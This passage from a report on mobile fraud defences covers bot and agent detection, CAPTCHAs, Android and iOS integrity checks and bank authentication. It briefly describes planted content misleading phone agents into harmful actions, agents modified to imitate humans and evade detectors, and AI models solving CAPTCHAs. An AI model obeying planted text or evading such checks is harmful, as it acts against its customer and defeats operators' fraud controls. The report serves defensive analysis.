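where *N* is the number of tasks, *e* is the share in which the agent meets planted content, *m* is the share of those in which the content misleads it, and *s* is the share of misled tasks that the remaining safeguards fail to stop. As a hypothetical example, take a million tasks, of which one in 10,000 meets planted content. If that content misleads the agent 40% of the time and confirmation stops nine out of ten resulting actions, four harmful outcomes remain. The benchmarks provide estimates of *m*, but nobody has published *e* or *s* for phone-interface agents, and *e* will rise if fraudsters find that planting such content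 pays.

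## Can an app tell an agent from a person?

An app can often tell an agent from a person, as long as nobody has modified the agent to seem human. In controlled tests, detectors have separated ordinary AI agents from people almost perfectly, but none of the studies below used a commercial app's live traffic. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether a session is fraudulent, because some honest customers use automation and many frauds involve only people.

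### What an app can observe

An app can measure what happens on its own screens, and its servers receive requests from every account.

Behavioural signals are measurements of how someone handles the device, such as touch movement, timing and device motion. They are evidence of whether a person or a program is producing the input, but not proof, since a person who has a tremor or puts the phone on a stand may also produce unusual readings.

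Device and network details, such as the phone's model, software version and network address, help show where a session came from and whether several accounts share equipment, but they reveal less about who is in control. A customer's own assistant, for example, opens the app on the customer's usual phone and home network.

The order of an account's actions is evidence of what it is used for. Most people look around a shopping app before they review something, while an account that exists only to post reviews may go straight to one product. However, a real buyer who followed a link in a receipt may do the same.

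Patterns across many accounts are evidence of common control. If fifty new accounts post reviews praising the same restaurant in one evening, somebody probably organised the reviews, whether fifty workers or one agent wrote them.

### From signals to a score

A detector learns from sessions that people have already labelled as human or automated. During training it gives each measurement a weight, then it combines the weighted measurements into one number. Querejeta-Azurmendi, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *ZKSENSE*, publish the formula for their phone-based detector, which is typical of the simpler kind:

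*s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = c + Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − Mᵢ) / Sᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is one measurement. Subtracting its usual value, *Mᵢ*, and dividing by its usual spread, *Sᵢ*, puts all the measurements on a common scale. The weight *wᵢ* sets how much each measurement counts, and *c* is a constant. The score *s* lies between 0 and 1.

The app's operator then chooses a threshold at which to act. A stricter threshold catches more bots and also stops more customers. If *t* is the threshold, the operator wants to keep this total low:

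*cost(t) = F × m(t) × L + H × b(t) × D*

*F* is the number of fraudulent sessions, *m(t)* the share that the detector misses and *L* the average loss from each. *H* is the number of honest sessions, *b(t)* the share that the detector stops and *D* the cost of stopping one. Making the threshold stricter lowers *m* and raises *b*. Honest sessions usually far outnumber fraudulent ones, so stopping even a small share of the honest ones can be expensive. The same imbalance would make most of a model provider's misuse alarms false.

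The formula also explains two common pieces of advice. The first is to be stricter at the checkout than on a search page, because losses there are larger. Google Cloud's *Best practices for protection from automated threats* recommends score thresholds for payment steps. The second is to require an extra check instead of blocking the customer, which lowers *D*. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for mobile applications* suggests asking for a second proof of identity when a login has a low score (on Google's scale, low means risky) and sending risky comments to a moderator. It also suggests running the detector without acting on its results at first, then choosing a threshold based on real traffic.

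A detector can catch every agent and still be wrong most of the time. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues trained thousands of small detectors on different combinations of measurements. One that used a single measurement caught all the agents only because it labelled every session an agent. People, bots and agents each made up a third of the test, so two-thirds of its labels were wrong.

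### Early tests on phones

Research on distinguishing human from automated phone use predates AI agents. For *BeCAPTCHA*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) recruited 600 volunteers through an app that recorded them doing simple tasks on their own phones, without supervision. The detector used a single drag gesture to distinguish people from bots. The researchers tested it on artificial gestures, which they generated in two ways, rather than on gestures from real bots.

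When the researchers trained the detector on both kinds of artificial gesture, its best version classified 96.5% of gestures correctly from touch alone and 99.8% with motion data added. When they trained it on one kind and tested it on the other, accuracy from touch alone fell to between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding motion data raised this to between 82% and 86% in one case, but only to between 54% and 69% when they swapped the training and test kinds. More training examples made the results on the unfamiliar kind worse, probably because the detector was learning features specific to the kind it was trained on.

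That weakness matters more than the 99.8%, because a fraudster can switch to software the detector has never seen, and the app's operator may not find out for some time.

ZKSENSE uses more realistic human data, but from only ten people. They did their daily browsing for 22 days in a browser that recorded 7,736 taps and the slight phone movement each tap caused. The researchers also used software to generate 25,921 taps on four of the volunteers' phones. The detector caught 95% of the automated taps, with a reported overall accuracy of 92%.

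Their main contribution is a way to protect privacy. The phone itself makes the judgement and sends the server only the result and a cryptographic proof that the calculation was done correctly, so the raw sensor readings never leave the phone. Many people would probably welcome this, since 76% of BeCAPTCHA's volunteers thought that apps using biometric information invade privacy, although 82% would share such information anonymously for better security.

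But the proof can't show that the sensor readings were genuine. Querejeta-Azurmendi and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't control the phone's operating system, though a fraudster who owns the phone may well do so. Device attestation is meant to close this gap.

### Tests on AI agents

The most thorough recent evaluation, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), covers desktop websites. The researchers built a site where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven AI agents each made about 1,000 visits, and 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. The researchers then trained a detector to identify which of the seven agents, or a person, had made each visit.

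The detector's F1 score combines how many cases it finds with how often its labels are right, and has a maximum of 1. The detector scored 0.999 using behavioural signals alone, but only 0.82 using details of the browser and computer, largely because three of the agents could look identical when they ran on the same machine.

The detector did much worse on a task missing from its training, scoring between 0.63 and 0.80 with behavioural signals alone. Confusing one agent with another also lowers the score, so these figures don't mean that it mistook a third of the agents for people. Adding the browser and computer details brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this may overstate how well it detects agents. The agents ran on a handful of machines, while each student brought a different one, so the detector could partly have learned to recognise the laboratory's equipment. Wang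 and colleagues also warn that agents and people may have the same browser and computer details in practice.

Another limit is that an agent may finish a task before the detector reaches its best performance. The detector needed about a minute of activity to do so with both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes with behavioural signals alone. The two fastest agents in the Fudan tests finished an average phone task in under a minute.

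For comparison, the researchers put the site behind the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Cloudflare fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare, because the researchers had trained their own detector on these same seven agents, while the free controls mainly target software that collects web pages.

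Choudhary and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested four detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a web browser. The detectors could label a session only as "human" or "bot". Three labelled 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. The fourth labelled them all as bots, but it relied on signals that the researchers consider coincidental and therefore fragile. When the researchers added "agent" as a third label, the detectors identified every agent session correctly.

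Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the problem was making detectors choose between only two options, person or bot. But the original detectors seem to have learned only from people and simulated bots, so much of the improvement may come from adding examples of agents to the training data. The human data also came from a public collection of people solving puzzles, while the agent filled in forms, read articles and logged in, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell those activities apart.

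For *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded people and agents using 21 phone apps. Unmodified agents were easy to detect, but imitating human behaviour weakened some detectors. Methods that work well against today's agents may therefore not keep working. Wang and colleagues expect a similar contest between agents and detectors on the web, where the agents they tested did not actively try to avoid detection.

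These experiments are good evidence that ordinary agents currently behave differently from people, but much weaker evidence of how many fraudulent agents a real app would catch. A real app's customers include people of all ages, on old phones and bad connections, and real fraudsters don't take part in studies.

### Why puzzles have lost value

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from software, such as copying distorted letters or picking the images that contain a bus. Services place CAPTCHAs before steps that fraudsters like to automate, especially creating accounts.

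Software has become much better at solving CAPTCHAs. In May 2025, the best agents trailed people by 53 percentage points on the 20 puzzle types in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025). A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general AI models on ten types, and the best model solved an average of 90%. The puzzles differ, so the scores don't show exactly how much software improved, but a puzzle that a general-purpose model usually solves is no longer much of a barrier.

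The other models varied widely, and the weakest solved 9%. Harder versions of five puzzle types reduced the best model's score to 62%. Its score fell more, from 88% to 24%, when the test also checked how it had reached its answers, which was possible for eight puzzle types. With this check, the highest score of any model was 45%.

Song and colleagues tested models on simulated pages, while live services have defences besides the puzzle. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Even a low success rate can be enough for a fraudster if a service allows unlimited attempts.

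Making CAPTCHAs harder isn't a good defence, because legitimate users have to solve them too and click-farm workers can solve them by hand. Querejeta-Azurmendi and colleagues cite research in which people took an average of 9.8 seconds to solve a visual CAPTCHA, and half of those given an audio one gave up. They also cite a survey that found CAPTCHAs to be the main source of difficulty for visually impaired users.

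Google has begun to move away from puzzles. In April 2026 it expanded its reCAPTCHA service into a product that assesses people, bots and AI agents, according to heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles*. For most users, the checks run unnoticed in the background. Suspicious activity can trigger a QR-code challenge that requires a human to take part, according to *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026). The stated aim is to make automated fraud unprofitable. However, the challenge tests whether a person is present and does little to establish whether that person is honest.

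### Patterns across accounts

Fake reviews that look ordinary individually often have something in common, such as the equipment used to post them, their timing or the business they promote.

Suppose that fake accounts look only slightly more suspicious than real ones, by 0.2 standard deviations on a detector's score (a standard deviation is the typical spread between customers). No operator could act on such a small difference in a single account. But if the accounts vary independently of one another, the average score of a group of *n* fake accounts differs from what chance would produce by

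*0.2 × √n*

standard deviations. For 400 accounts that comes to 4, which would be very unlikely for 400 ordinary customers. The numbers are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the operator already knows which accounts belong together, often the hardest part. An operator who tries enough groupings will also find some that look suspicious by chance.

These patterns also last longer because hiding them costs more. Once somebody has made an agent behave more like a person, they can copy the improvement to every phone they own for almost nothing. But making accounts look unrelated means paying for more phones, phone numbers and connections as the number of accounts grows.

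*Google reCAPTCHA v3 scoring anomaly* (2025), by an anonymous app operator, describes the problem with judging requests one at a time. Each registration request received a fairly safe score, but together the requests looked to the operator like a single attack. Nobody has confirmed this report, so it is only an illustration. Google's newer product links activity from registration to payment. Zhen says this broader view reduced account takeovers by 51% on average, but doesn't explain how the figure was measured. The case for detection across accounts is based mostly on reasoning, because none of the experiments described earlier tested it.

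The approach fails when there is no group to find. An account takeover may consist of one login and one transfer. If malware carries it out on the victim's phone, the device and network will also look normal. A scammer may need only one convincing message, and the app that carries it may have no other victim to compare. In these cases, *n* in the formula is 1 and the difference stays at 0.2.

Groups can also be innocent. Students in a hall of residence share a network, and a band's fans may all review a new album on the night it comes out. Detection is also slow, because a pattern becomes visible only after several cases. Google Cloud advises shops to report confirmed fraud and disputed card payments to its detector, but by then the first victims have lost money.

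### Software is not the same as fraud

The question "is this software?" has a different answer from "is this fraud?" in many ordinary cases.

| | Honest activity | Harmful activity |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the app | A customer buys shoes | A click-farm worker posts fake reviews, or a deceived customer sends money to a scammer |
| Software operates the app | Voice control helps a disabled customer, or an assistant orders groceries | An agent posts fake reviews, malware makes a transfer, or planted text misleads a customer's assistant |

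An automation detector can't tell fraud from legitimate use. It would let through a deceived customer, who is human and using their own phone, and it might stop a disabled customer. Querejeta-Azurmendi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their system with people who use voice commands, whose phones don't move in response to a finger.

How much automation reveals about fraud depends on how common it is among honest customers. When an app discovers that software is operating a session, the odds of fraud change as follows:

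*new odds = old odds × (share of fraudulent sessions that use software ÷ share of honest sessions that use software)*

Suppose that software operates the app in half of all fraudulent sessions but in only 0.5% of honest ones. Detecting software then multiplies the odds of fraud by 100. If assistants become popular and the honest share rises to 10%, detecting software multiplies the odds by only five, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

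Some companies have begun to assess automation and fraud separately. Google Cloud can return "automation" as one reason for a score, alongside others such as unusually high traffic. Its newer product lets a business set rules based on the risk score, the type of automation and the agent's identity, so a shop could admit a known shopping assistant and still block a person whose behaviour looks fraudulent.

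Identifying an agent usually requires its cooperation. Under one emerging web standard, Web Bot Auth, an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a website can verify who runs it. Participation is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as not taking part, so a missing signature is weak evidence of bad intent. A valid signature can show which company's assistant is making the request, but not whether text planted by a fraudster has misled the assistant.

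## What can the phone's operating system and an app's own checks block?

Android can block a lot of malware before it reaches a banking app, and it can alert the bank when another app may be controlling the phone. It can do much less to stop a fraudster who runs an agent on ordinary phones, and very little to stop a victim who has decided to pay a scammer.

| Safeguard | What it checks | Who acts on the result | What it mainly affects |
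|---|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity | Whether the phone and app are genuine, and whether other apps could control the screen | The bank or other app maker | Malware, and a fraudster's modified or simulated phones |
| Accessibility limits | Which apps may read and operate other apps | Google's app reviewers and the phone | Malware, and agents sold as ordinary apps |
| Play Protect | Whether an app is harmful or asks for risky permissions | The phone | Malware |
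| Call and screen-sharing protections | Whether an unknown caller may be watching, or a bank is really calling | The phone and its owner | Scams run by people |
| One-time code delay | Which app or website a texted code is for | The phone | Malware |
| Computer Control permission | Which assistant is asking, and whether the owner agrees | The phone and its owner | A victim's misled agent |

### Checking the phone and the app

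Device attestation is a signed statement from the phone's platform that the device and the app are genuine and unmodified. On Android, Google recommends getting one through its Play Integrity API, which an app can call when a customer does something important. Google reports more than 20 billion of these checks a day. *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025) lists Uber, TikTok, Stripe and Paytm among the API's users.

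According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, the basic results show whether the app matches the version on Google Play, whether the phone is a certified Android device and whether the customer got the app from Google Play. App makers can also request results that show whether Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, is on and has found anything, and whether other running apps could capture the screen, draw over it or control it.

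On Android 13 and later, a phone passes the standard device check only if its hardware proves that the startup software is locked and that the phone runs a manufacturer's certified version of Android. Rooted phones, on which someone has gained full administrative control, fail the check, and emulators normally do too.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a customer uses their bank's app to send £400 to a builder.

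1. The app calculates a short code, called a hash, from the payment details. It sends the hash to Google Play and asks for a verdict.
2. Google Play returns an encrypted message containing the verdict, the time and the same hash. The app passes this message to the bank's server with the payment request.
3. The server obtains the decrypted verdict and checks that the app's name and the hash match this payment and that the verdict is recent. These checks make it hard to reuse a good verdict from another payment.
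4. The server reads the results for the app, the phone, the customer's Google Play account and any other apps that could control the screen.
5. The bank approves the payment, asks the customer to do something first, or refuses.

Google supplies the verdict, but the bank decides whether to approve the payment. If the verdict shows that another app could control the screen, Google advises the bank to challenge the customer before denying access. The bank can display a ready-made prompt that asks the customer to close the risky app, and then request a new verdict. If the problem remains, the bank can require more proof of identity or refuse the payment.

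This warning is useful against malware because the customer's phone and the bank's app are both genuine, so the other results may look normal. PromptSpy's operators gained remote control through an accessibility service, which is the kind of access the warning covers.

But the warning is based on an app's permissions, not its behaviour, so a legitimate remote-support tool could also trigger it. Google tells the bank whether the other app came from Google Play or the phone's manufacturer, but doesn't identify the app, to protect privacy. Sometimes the bank gets no result, for example because the phone has an old version of the Play Store.

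Elliott and Lynch report that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This is weak evidence about fraud. The figure comes from Google, which doesn't define "unauthorised use" there, and the category may include pirated copies of apps. Companies that adopt these checks may also take more care over security in general.

### A genuine phone can carry a dishonest payment

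Attestation shows that a phone and an app are genuine, not that the person or the purpose is honest. A fraudster with a thousand ordinary phones can pass attestation on all of them. An assistant that has been misled into acting against its customer can also pass, because it runs on the customer's genuine phone, where it uses the customer's own account.

Scammers don't need a compromised phone either. Victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026 (about 13,600 of 16,821 cases), according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). In most of these cases, the scammers never gained direct control of the victim's account. Some victims paid in cash, so attestation had nothing to check, but many of the others could have paid from a phone that passed every test.

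Two optional Play Integrity features could help against phone farms. One counts how often an app on a phone has requested verdicts in the past hour, which may reveal unusually busy devices. The other, device recall, lets an app maker attach up to three yes-or-no marks to a phone and read them even after a reset. Device recall was still in a trial version when Google described it.

For example, a review site could mark a phone whose owner posted fake reviews. If a new account appears on that phone, the site can still find the mark, so the fraudster has to replace the phone as well as the account. An honest person who buys the phone second-hand would also inherit the mark. Google records the month each mark was set, so the site could ignore old ones.

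### Which apps may operate other apps

Since 28 January 2026, Google Play's rules have explicitly banned apps from using an accessibility service to start, plan and carry out actions autonomously. Google (2025) presented this as a clarification of its existing rules. Its reasons include the risk that such apps will change settings or act without the user's consent.

Apps may still follow fixed rules written by a person, such as "if this happens, do that". Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* also exempts verified accessibility tools if their autonomous functions serve their main purpose of helping disabled people. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it helps some people who have difficulty using their hands.

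Google applies these rules when it reviews apps for Google Play, so they restrict honest companies that want to sell a phone-interface agent there. They don't restrict software that a fraudster installs on their own phone from elsewhere, or malware that comes from outside the store.

Technical limits can reach further than store rules. Android 16 lets app makers mark a screen, such as a login or payment page, as sensitive. The phone then stops other apps from using accessibility access to read that screen or press its buttons, unless they declare themselves accessibility tools. Google's *Enhancing Android Security* says that the store rejects apps that falsely declare this and that Play Protect blocks them on phones. The protection therefore depends partly on Play Protect detecting false declarations.

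Developers can mark a screen with one line of code. Apps that already used an older Android protection against hidden overlays get the new protection automatically. An engineer at the financial company Revolut said the company had built its own defence against such malware and could now gradually replace it.

Advanced Protection is a single switch for Android's strongest security settings. In Android 17, it removes accessibility access from every app that isn't labelled an accessibility tool (Liderman, 2026, *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*). This should be a strong defence against malware that operates banking apps, but it protects only people who have turned it on.

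Android's Live Threat Detection also uses an AI model on the phone to look for suspicious behaviour by apps after they are installed. In May 2026, Liderman announced new warnings about apps that forward text messages or use accessibility access to keep nearly invisible content on the screen. Google planned to add broader monitoring, including for abuse of accessibility permissions, to some Android 17 phones in the second half of the year. Liderman gives no detection or false-positive rates.

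### Stopping malware at installation

Play Protect scans apps from Google Play and from elsewhere. Its strongest measure, enhanced fraud protection, blocks the installation of an app that comes from a source such as a web browser or messaging app and asks for a permission that fraudsters often abuse, such as reading text messages.

Google blocks these apps because, according to Google (2024), a large share of users ignored its earlier warnings or were tricked into dismissing them. Android also now prevents people from turning off Play Protect during a phone call, in case a scammer is telling them to.

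RatHat seems to be the kind of malware this block is meant to stop, since victims install it from outside the official store and it reads their messages. The block is probably less useful against Android.Phantom, which committed advertising fraud in its own hidden browser and didn't need to control a banking app.

Google reports that it blocked 266 million risky installation attempts in 2025, in 185 markets with 2.8 billion Android devices. The attempts involved 872,000 different apps. These figures don't measure how much fraud the block prevented, because some of the apps may have been harmless, and some people who tried to install harmful ones might never have lost money.

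Singapore offers a better test because its police publish their own figures. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2024) and Google launched the block there first, in February 2024. By August, it had stopped nearly 900,000 installation attempts on more than 200,000 devices, according to Google (King, 2024, *How we’re strengthening online safety in Singapore*). By June 2025, the total had passed 2.49 million attempts on 550,000 devices (Tan, 2025, *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Mobile Security Roundtable*). Both totals work out to about 4.5 attempts per device, so the block may have protected far fewer people than the number of attempts suggests.

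These counts come from Google and its government partners. The independent evidence is the number of scams that victims reported to the police:

- Victims reported 1,899 malware scams in 2023 and lost at least S$34.1 million, according to ZDNET's *Singapore struggles with scams as cybercrime cases keep climbing* (2024).
- In the first half of 2024 there were only 95 cases, according to a Straits Times article on Magzter (2024). That is about 90% below the average for half of 2023.

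A fall that large is good evidence that the country's measures worked as a whole. It doesn't show how much Google's block contributed, because banks and the authorities introduced other measures over the same period. The Straits Times credited all of them.

The Singapore Police Force's *Advisory on the Prevalence of Malware Scams Affecting Android Users* (November 2024) said that scammers could now get malware past Android's controls only by deceiving users into turning off the new protection. Malware scams have continued since then. scam.sg's *News Summary* of a later police advisory reports 128 cases since February 2025, with losses of at least S$2.4 million. Police recorded at least eight cases of a scam aimed at older people between 1 April and 18 June 2026, with losses of at least S$69,000, according to *Singapore Android users lose over US$53,000 in less than 3 months* (Chen, 2026).

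Total losses from malware scams are a poor measure of progress. Daily Excelsior's *Singapore lost SGD 1.1 billion to scams in 2024* (2025) reports that a single malware case in 2024 cost about S$125 million in cryptocurrency. Losses would therefore probably have fallen sharply in 2025 even if ordinary criminals had been just as successful as before.

### Calls, shared screens and one-time codes

Some protections apply when a scammer is talking to the victim. In one, the phone warns people who open a participating financial app while sharing their screen during a call with a number that isn't in their contacts. The warning includes a button that ends both the call and the screen sharing. People have to wait 30 seconds before they can continue, which Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes as a way to break the scammer's "spell".

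Google began testing this in the United Kingdom in 2025 with the banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. It later added Brazil and India, then the United States in December 2025. Android Authority's *Android's in-call scam protection goes live in the US* (2025) names JPMorganChase and Cash App as the US partners. Google says the British test helped thousands of users end calls that might have cost them money, but it doesn't say how many people waited 30 seconds and then paid the scammer.

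Android can also hide login fields and payment screens during live screen sharing. In October 2026, Google began extending this from ordinary apps to its Chrome browser and to web pages displayed inside apps, on phones with Android 15 or later. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes a check on callers who claim to be from a bank. The phone checks through the bank's app whether the bank is calling, and hangs up if it isn't. This works only for participating banks whose app the customer has installed and signed in to.

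One-time codes need their own protection against malware that reads messages. In Android 15, Google stopped most apps from reading them in notifications. Android 17 extends an existing delay on codes in text messages. If a message names the website its code is for, most unrelated apps can't read the message until three hours after it arrives, when the code has normally expired. The app the code is meant for and the phone's main messaging app can still read it immediately.

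Liderman describes this as hiding codes from most apps for three hours. Google's developer guide, *Behavior changes*, is more specific and mentions two standard message formats that identify the intended app or website. The delay may therefore not cover codes that a bank sends as plain text.

Google also planned a change for early December 2026 that would stop apps on Pixel and some other phones from secretly forwarding calls. Scammers use call forwarding to intercept verification codes. The owner will also get a warning before a forwarding code typed on the dial pad takes effect. None of these measures can stop a victim from reading a verification code aloud to a scammer.

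### What Android Computer Control allows

Android Computer Control, the system permission described at the start, is safer than accessibility access in one important way. Only an assistant that came with the phone can hold it, so a fraudster can't obtain it by persuading a victim to install an app and approve a request. The main risk is therefore that somebody will mislead the assistant.

Besides approving each app on first use, the owner can choose in the settings whether Gemini may always use screen automation, must ask every time or may not use it. 9to5Google found that the default in a test version was "ask every time". While Gemini is working, the phone shows a notification that the owner can't dismiss. Google also plans to add a record of which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used.

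App makers have less control. They decide what an assistant can do through functions they write for it, but when it operates the app's screens instead, "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control", according to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* (the OEM is the phone's manufacturer). Google says that an assistant may limit which apps it operates, but the guide describes no setting that lets an app maker opt out. An app can still require a fingerprint or PIN before a payment, whether a person or an assistant is operating it.

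Google has described Gemini's safeguards on purchases in stronger and weaker terms. When it announced the feature in February, Google (2026) said it designs Gemini to alert users before sensitive tasks such as purchases. It later said it designs Gemini to require confirmation before buying anything. But on its help page, Google says only that Gemini "may" hand control to the user to finalise a transaction, and lists a purchase without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes.

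Confirmation seems to be a feature of Gemini, not a rule that Android enforces on every assistant. The developer guide mentions confirmation only as an example of when an assistant might hand over control, so another manufacturer's assistant could follow different rules.

Gemini is also a poor tool for large-scale fraud on a fraudster's own phones. The help page lists support only on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 models, and only for adults in the United States or South Korea. At launch on the Galaxy S26, free accounts could make 5 automation requests a day and the most expensive subscription allowed 120, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits*.

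### Apple's approach

Apple's counterpart to Play Integrity is App Attest. An app creates a cryptographic key in the iPhone's secure hardware, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. The app then signs important requests with the key, and the app's server checks each signature before acting. Apple warns in its developer documentation that App Attest can't definitively identify a phone with a compromised operating system, and treats it as one part of a wider risk assessment.

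App Attest doesn't warn that another app may be controlling the screen, but such a warning is less necessary on iPhones. iOS gives ordinary apps no equivalent of Android's accessibility service, so one app can't read another's screen and press its buttons. Ordinary apps also can't search the owner's text messages for codes. These limits block the method that RatHat and PromptSpy use on Android, unless the iPhone's own security is breached. They don't stop phishing pages or persuasive callers.

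App makers also have more say over assistants on iPhones than on Android, because Siri depends on their support to act inside their apps.

### What the checks cost honest users

Some people replace the manufacturer's version of Android, perhaps for privacy or to keep an old phone working. Their phones fail the standard device check even if they are secure, so these people can't use a bank's app if it requires that check. A more lenient check accepts some uncertified phones, but Google offers no security assurances for them.

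The strictest check can exclude people who haven't modified their phones. On Android 13 and later, it requires security updates from the past year, so a phone fails once its manufacturer has gone a year without updating it. Honest customers may then have to buy a new phone to keep using their bank's app, and the check doesn't stop fraudsters who buy phones that pass.

There seem to be no published figures on how many honest customers fail these checks. At a bank with five million customers, even a 0.5% failure rate would leave 25,000 people needing another way to use their accounts. Elliott and Lynch recommend a trial period without enforcement, as Google Cloud does for bot detectors. This would at least show a bank how many customers it would lock out by enforcing the checks.

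Some of the software that disabled people use is exempt from some of these defences. Verified accessibility tools don't trigger the warning about apps that control the screen, and tools such as screen readers can still read screens marked as sensitive. But some disabled people may rely on password managers, automation tools or general assistants, which Google doesn't count as accessibility tools.

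Google tried to restrict apps' access to accessibility services in 2017 but retreated after developers with legitimate uses for them complained, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. Google's current rules allow an AI agent that operates apps for blind people, but only if the agent's maker convinces the company that the agent's main purpose is to help disabled people.

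## What can banks, shops and review sites check without spotting an agent?

Banks can block many account takeovers, and make stolen money harder to collect, without knowing whether a person or an agent operated the phone. They can do much less about a payment that a deceived customer wants to make. Review sites can make fake reviews more expensive, but the verified phone number that most platforms require can cost a fraudster as little as 8 cents.

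Most of the evidence on these controls predates March 2026, when Google launched its phone agent, so it shows how they perform against people, scripts and malware. The checks should work about as well against agents, because an agent can't produce a key it doesn't have. But cheaper labour lets a fraudster try more often, so more attempts can get past any control that sometimes fails.

### Replacing the code that victims read out

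A one-time code proves only that whoever typed it has seen it. Criminals commonly trick people into revealing codes, then use them to make a purchase or add the victim's card to a digital wallet, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body. UK Finance credits codes and similar checks with reducing the average loss. For purchases with stolen card details, that average fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million.

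A passkey removes the code. When a customer creates one, the phone generates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one. Logging in then takes four steps:

1. The bank sends the phone a random number.
2. The phone checks that the request comes from the bank's real website or app, and asks the customer for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
3. The phone signs the number with the private key.
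4. The bank verifies the signature with the public key.

With a passkey, the customer never sees anything they could read out to a caller, and a fake website can't obtain a signature that works on the real one. Some passkeys can be copied between a person's devices, so a bank may also bind the account to one registered phone.

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks in Singapore to strengthen resilience against phishing scams* (2024) announced that the country's major retail banks would stop using one-time codes for logins by customers who had a digital token on their phone. Malaysia's central bank had announced five measures in December 2022, including a single designated device per customer and a move away from texted codes, according to The Star's *Banks improvising on security features to combat scams, fraud* (2023).

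Reports of unauthorised malware and phishing transactions in Malaysia fell by 52% in 2024, according to central bank figures in Free Malaysia Today's *Banks blocked RM399mil in attempted fraudulent transactions in 2024* (2025). The banks had introduced several measures together, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from binding accounts to phones.

EU law generally requires "strong customer authentication", meaning at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found card fraud 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require these checks. Payments abroad differ in other ways too, so the lack of checks can't explain the whole gap. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European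 risk* (2025) reports that, in every country within the area, payments made without the checks also had more fraud. This is partly because fraudsters look for the exemptions.

Shops depend heavily on the bank's check of the cardholder, because the order may look normal. UK Finance describes criminals who advertise goods on fake social media profiles, buy each item from a real shop with somebody else's card, and keep the customer's money. The parcel presumably goes to the innocent customer's real address, so checking the address would reveal little.

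### When the customer gets a new phone

Banks need a way to let customers back in when they lose their phones. If a texted code is enough to register a new phone, a fraudster can ignore the passkey and steal the code.

Banks use step-up checks, which require extra proof of identity or consent before a risky action. After a change of phone, password or contact number, a bank might ask for an identity document or for approval from the old phone. It can also impose a waiting period, which gives the real account owner time to see an alert and object.

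These checks inconvenience people who really have changed phones. RinggitPlus' *Banks To Implement BNM’s Five Key Measures To Combat Financial Scams* reports that Malaysian customers temporarily cannot make online transactions when they first register a device. Someone whose phone breaks the day before rent is due might be unable to pay it online in time. A bank could reduce this problem by allowing small payments to existing payees during the wait.

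*The State of Passkeys* (2026), a survey by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the technology, found that recovery also worries employers considering passkeys for staff. In the survey, 89% of organisations were confident they could restore access after somebody lost a passkey. That figure doesn't show whether they could refuse an impostor who asked for the same help.

British banks have so far been better at limiting the damage from takeovers than at preventing them. UK Finance counted 25,180 cases of fraud through mobile banking apps in 2025, a record and 21% more than in 2024. Total losses fell by 10% to £43.9 million, or about £1,740 per case, down from £2,350. UK Finance attributes the lower average partly to better security and partly to customers using the apps for smaller transfers.

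Binding an account to a phone also makes the phone more valuable to a thief. BioCatch, which sells behavioural fraud detection, writes in the same report that fraud with stolen devices rose by 112% in 2025.

### Malware on the right phone

A passkey and a bound device confirm only that the bank is dealing with the customer's phone, so they don't help when malware is operating that phone. The malware may also have recorded the PIN, which PromptSpy was able to do.

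A fresh fingerprint check before each payment is harder to get past, because a criminal controlling the phone remotely can't supply the victim's fingerprint. But malware can cover the real request with a false one, so that the victim approves a payment they haven't seen. The bank then receives a valid approval from its customer, made on the customer's own phone.

Approval on a separate device helps more. *Phishing for trouble* (Tham, 2025) describes Singapore's plan for a hardware token that customers must connect to their device to approve high-value online transfers. A criminal who controls only the phone can't press a button on the token. But if the token has no screen, the customer still relies on the infected phone to show the amount and the recipient. Tham also warns that the token could unsettle less tech-savvy customers.

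This is not currently the largest gap for British banks. BioCatch reports that malware and remote-access fraud have declined while criminals put more effort into persuading people.

### Why a deceived customer passes every identity check

Suppose a woman believes she has found a good investment. She opens her bank's app on her own phone, logs in with her passkey, enters the account details correctly and confirms the payment with her fingerprint. If the bank phoned her, she would answer its security questions correctly too. Every check correctly shows that she is the customer and wants to pay, but she is mistaken about what will happen to the money.

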